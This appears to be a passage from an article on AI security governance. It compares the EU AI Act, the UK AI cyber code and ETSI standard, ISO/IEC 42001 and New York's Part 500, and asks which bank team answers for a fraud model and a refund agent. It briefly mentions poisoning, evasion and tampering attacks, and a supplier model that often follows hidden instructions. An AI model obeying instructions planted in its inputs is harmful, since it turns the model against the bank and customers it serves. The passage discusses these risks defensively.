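The EU AI Act distinguishes "providers", who develop an AI system or market it under their own name, from "deployers", who use one in their work. Its main security duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud.

The bank's fraud model would therefore be exempt from these duties if it were used only to detect fraud. But the credit department, which neither built nor secured the model, also uses its scores to set card limits. A regulator might well regard that as assessing creditworthiness, which would make the duties apply. If the bank had bought the model from a supplier that sold it only for detecting fraud, Article 25 could make the bank the provider for changing its purpose.

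Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system to ensure an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, tampered components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. This list covers most of the attacks on the fraud model. Article 15 does not specify how much resistance is appropriate, but technical standards are supposed to clarify this.

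Article 17 comes closest to assigning responsibility to a particular team. It requires providers to have a quality management system that includes testing procedures, data management and an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The provider writes that framework itself, so it could make either the CISO or the head of data science accountable for testing the model and still comply. The Act treats banks that follow the internal governance rules in EU financial law as meeting most of Article 17, but not its requirements on risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents.

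Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider. They must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which would rule out a junior analyst who can't switch the system off.

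These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were late, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

The law has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Makers of the most capable models must test them against attack and protect them from theft and tampering. These duties are consistent with the view of most of Saeri and colleagues' experts, but they don't relieve a bank of responsibility for what it builds on such a model.

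### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The code is voluntary and has 13 principles, which ETSI used as the basis for its own standard. An organisation must meet the standard's mandatory provisions to claim compliance, and a customer can make compliance a condition of a contract.

The code is much more specific than the EU Act about what to assess. Under the code, developers and system operators model the threats to a system and review them regularly. They give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and assess the risk of those permissions. Developers test a model's security before releasing it, and operators test again before deployment, preferably using independent testers with relevant skills.

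The code also covers risks that one party can't fix. A developer who finds such a threat has to tell the operator, who can then allow for it in their own threat model. For example, a supplier that knows its model often follows hidden instructions should tell the bank. If an outside company is responsible for a risk, the operator should seek assurance that the company can deal with it.

Like the Act, the code assigns duties to roles, not departments. At the bank, the data science team is the obvious "developer" of the fraud model. The "system operator" could be the engineers who run it, the card fraud department that uses it or the security team that protects the server. If each assumes another is the operator, nobody does the second round of testing.

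### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and independent auditors can certify that a company follows it. The company must assess the risks of its AI, decide how to treat them, and consider how its systems could affect individuals and society. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk.

Clause 5.3 requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority for the relevant roles and make them known. The standard's controls also cover how responsibilities are divided between the company and its suppliers, partners and customers. A company that has done this properly has at least documented who is responsible for each model.

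The standard doesn't prescribe how to divide responsibility, and a certificate covers the management system, not the strength of any model. An auditor can confirm that the bank named the head of card fraud as the fraud model's owner and recorded the risk acceptance, but a certificate wouldn't show whether split supermarket purchases still get past the model.

### New York's financial regulator

In October 2024 the New York State Department of Financial Services wrote to the banks, insurers and other firms it supervises about cybersecurity risks from AI. The letter explained how the department's existing cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, applies to AI, and added no new requirements. A firm's risk assessment must cover its own use of AI, the AI its suppliers use, and any weaknesses in AI applications that could endanger its systems or confidential data. The firm must review the assessment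 at least once a year, and whenever a change in its business or technology materially changes its cyber risk.

Part 500 goes further than the other rules in assigning duties to specific people. Each firm must have a CISO, who reports in writing to the board at least once a year. The board must understand enough about cybersecurity to oversee it, and must confirm that management has allocated enough resources. Every April, the CISO and the firm's highest-ranking executive sign either a statement that the firm materially complied with the regulation in the previous year or an admission that it didn't. A firm can hire an outside CISO, but it remains responsible for complying.

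This gives a CISO a strong personal reason to find out which models the firm runs. But the department's letter mainly covers deepfakes, AI-assisted hacking, the theft of confidential data and weaknesses at suppliers. It doesn't cover criminals who get past a fraud model by making purchases that look ordinary. The CISO and the card fraud team could each reasonably leave such an attack to the other, the CISO because it is card fraud and the team because it is an attack on a computer system.

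### Who answers inside the company?

| Rule | What the organisation has to assess | Whom the rule names | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Resistance to poisoning, evasion and other attacks | The provider and the deployer | Which managers and staff are responsible |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Threats, permissions, and security before release and deployment | Developers, system operators and data custodians | Which department fills each role |
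| ISO/IEC 42001 | Risks from AI and its effects on people | Top management | Every role below top management |
| New York's Part 500 | Cyber risks, including those from AI | The CISO and the highest-ranking executive | Who answers for each model |

Lawmakers have a sensible reason to let each company choose which team is accountable. At a small insurer, one person may both build and secure the models, while a large bank may have a model risk department with more expertise than either its data science team or its security team. A law that made every CISO accountable for every model would hold some of them responsible for systems they have no power to stop.

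That freedom lets a company comply without settling who is responsible. The bank could hold an ISO certificate and sign its New York statement on time even if nobody had ever tried to get a fraudulent payment past the model. The EU's security duties might not apply to the model, and the UK code is optional.

The bank can list the duties set by the rules and contracts and assign each one to a named person. For the refund agent, the CISO might answer for its permissions and for switching on the supplier's filters. The head of customer disputes might answer for the refunds it pays, and so for the $500 limit. Whoever negotiates the contract should get the right to see the supplier's logs and to receive advance notice of new settings. A named security engineer should read each notice when it arrives, because a setting like the one Securosis described can take effect long before the next annual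 review.
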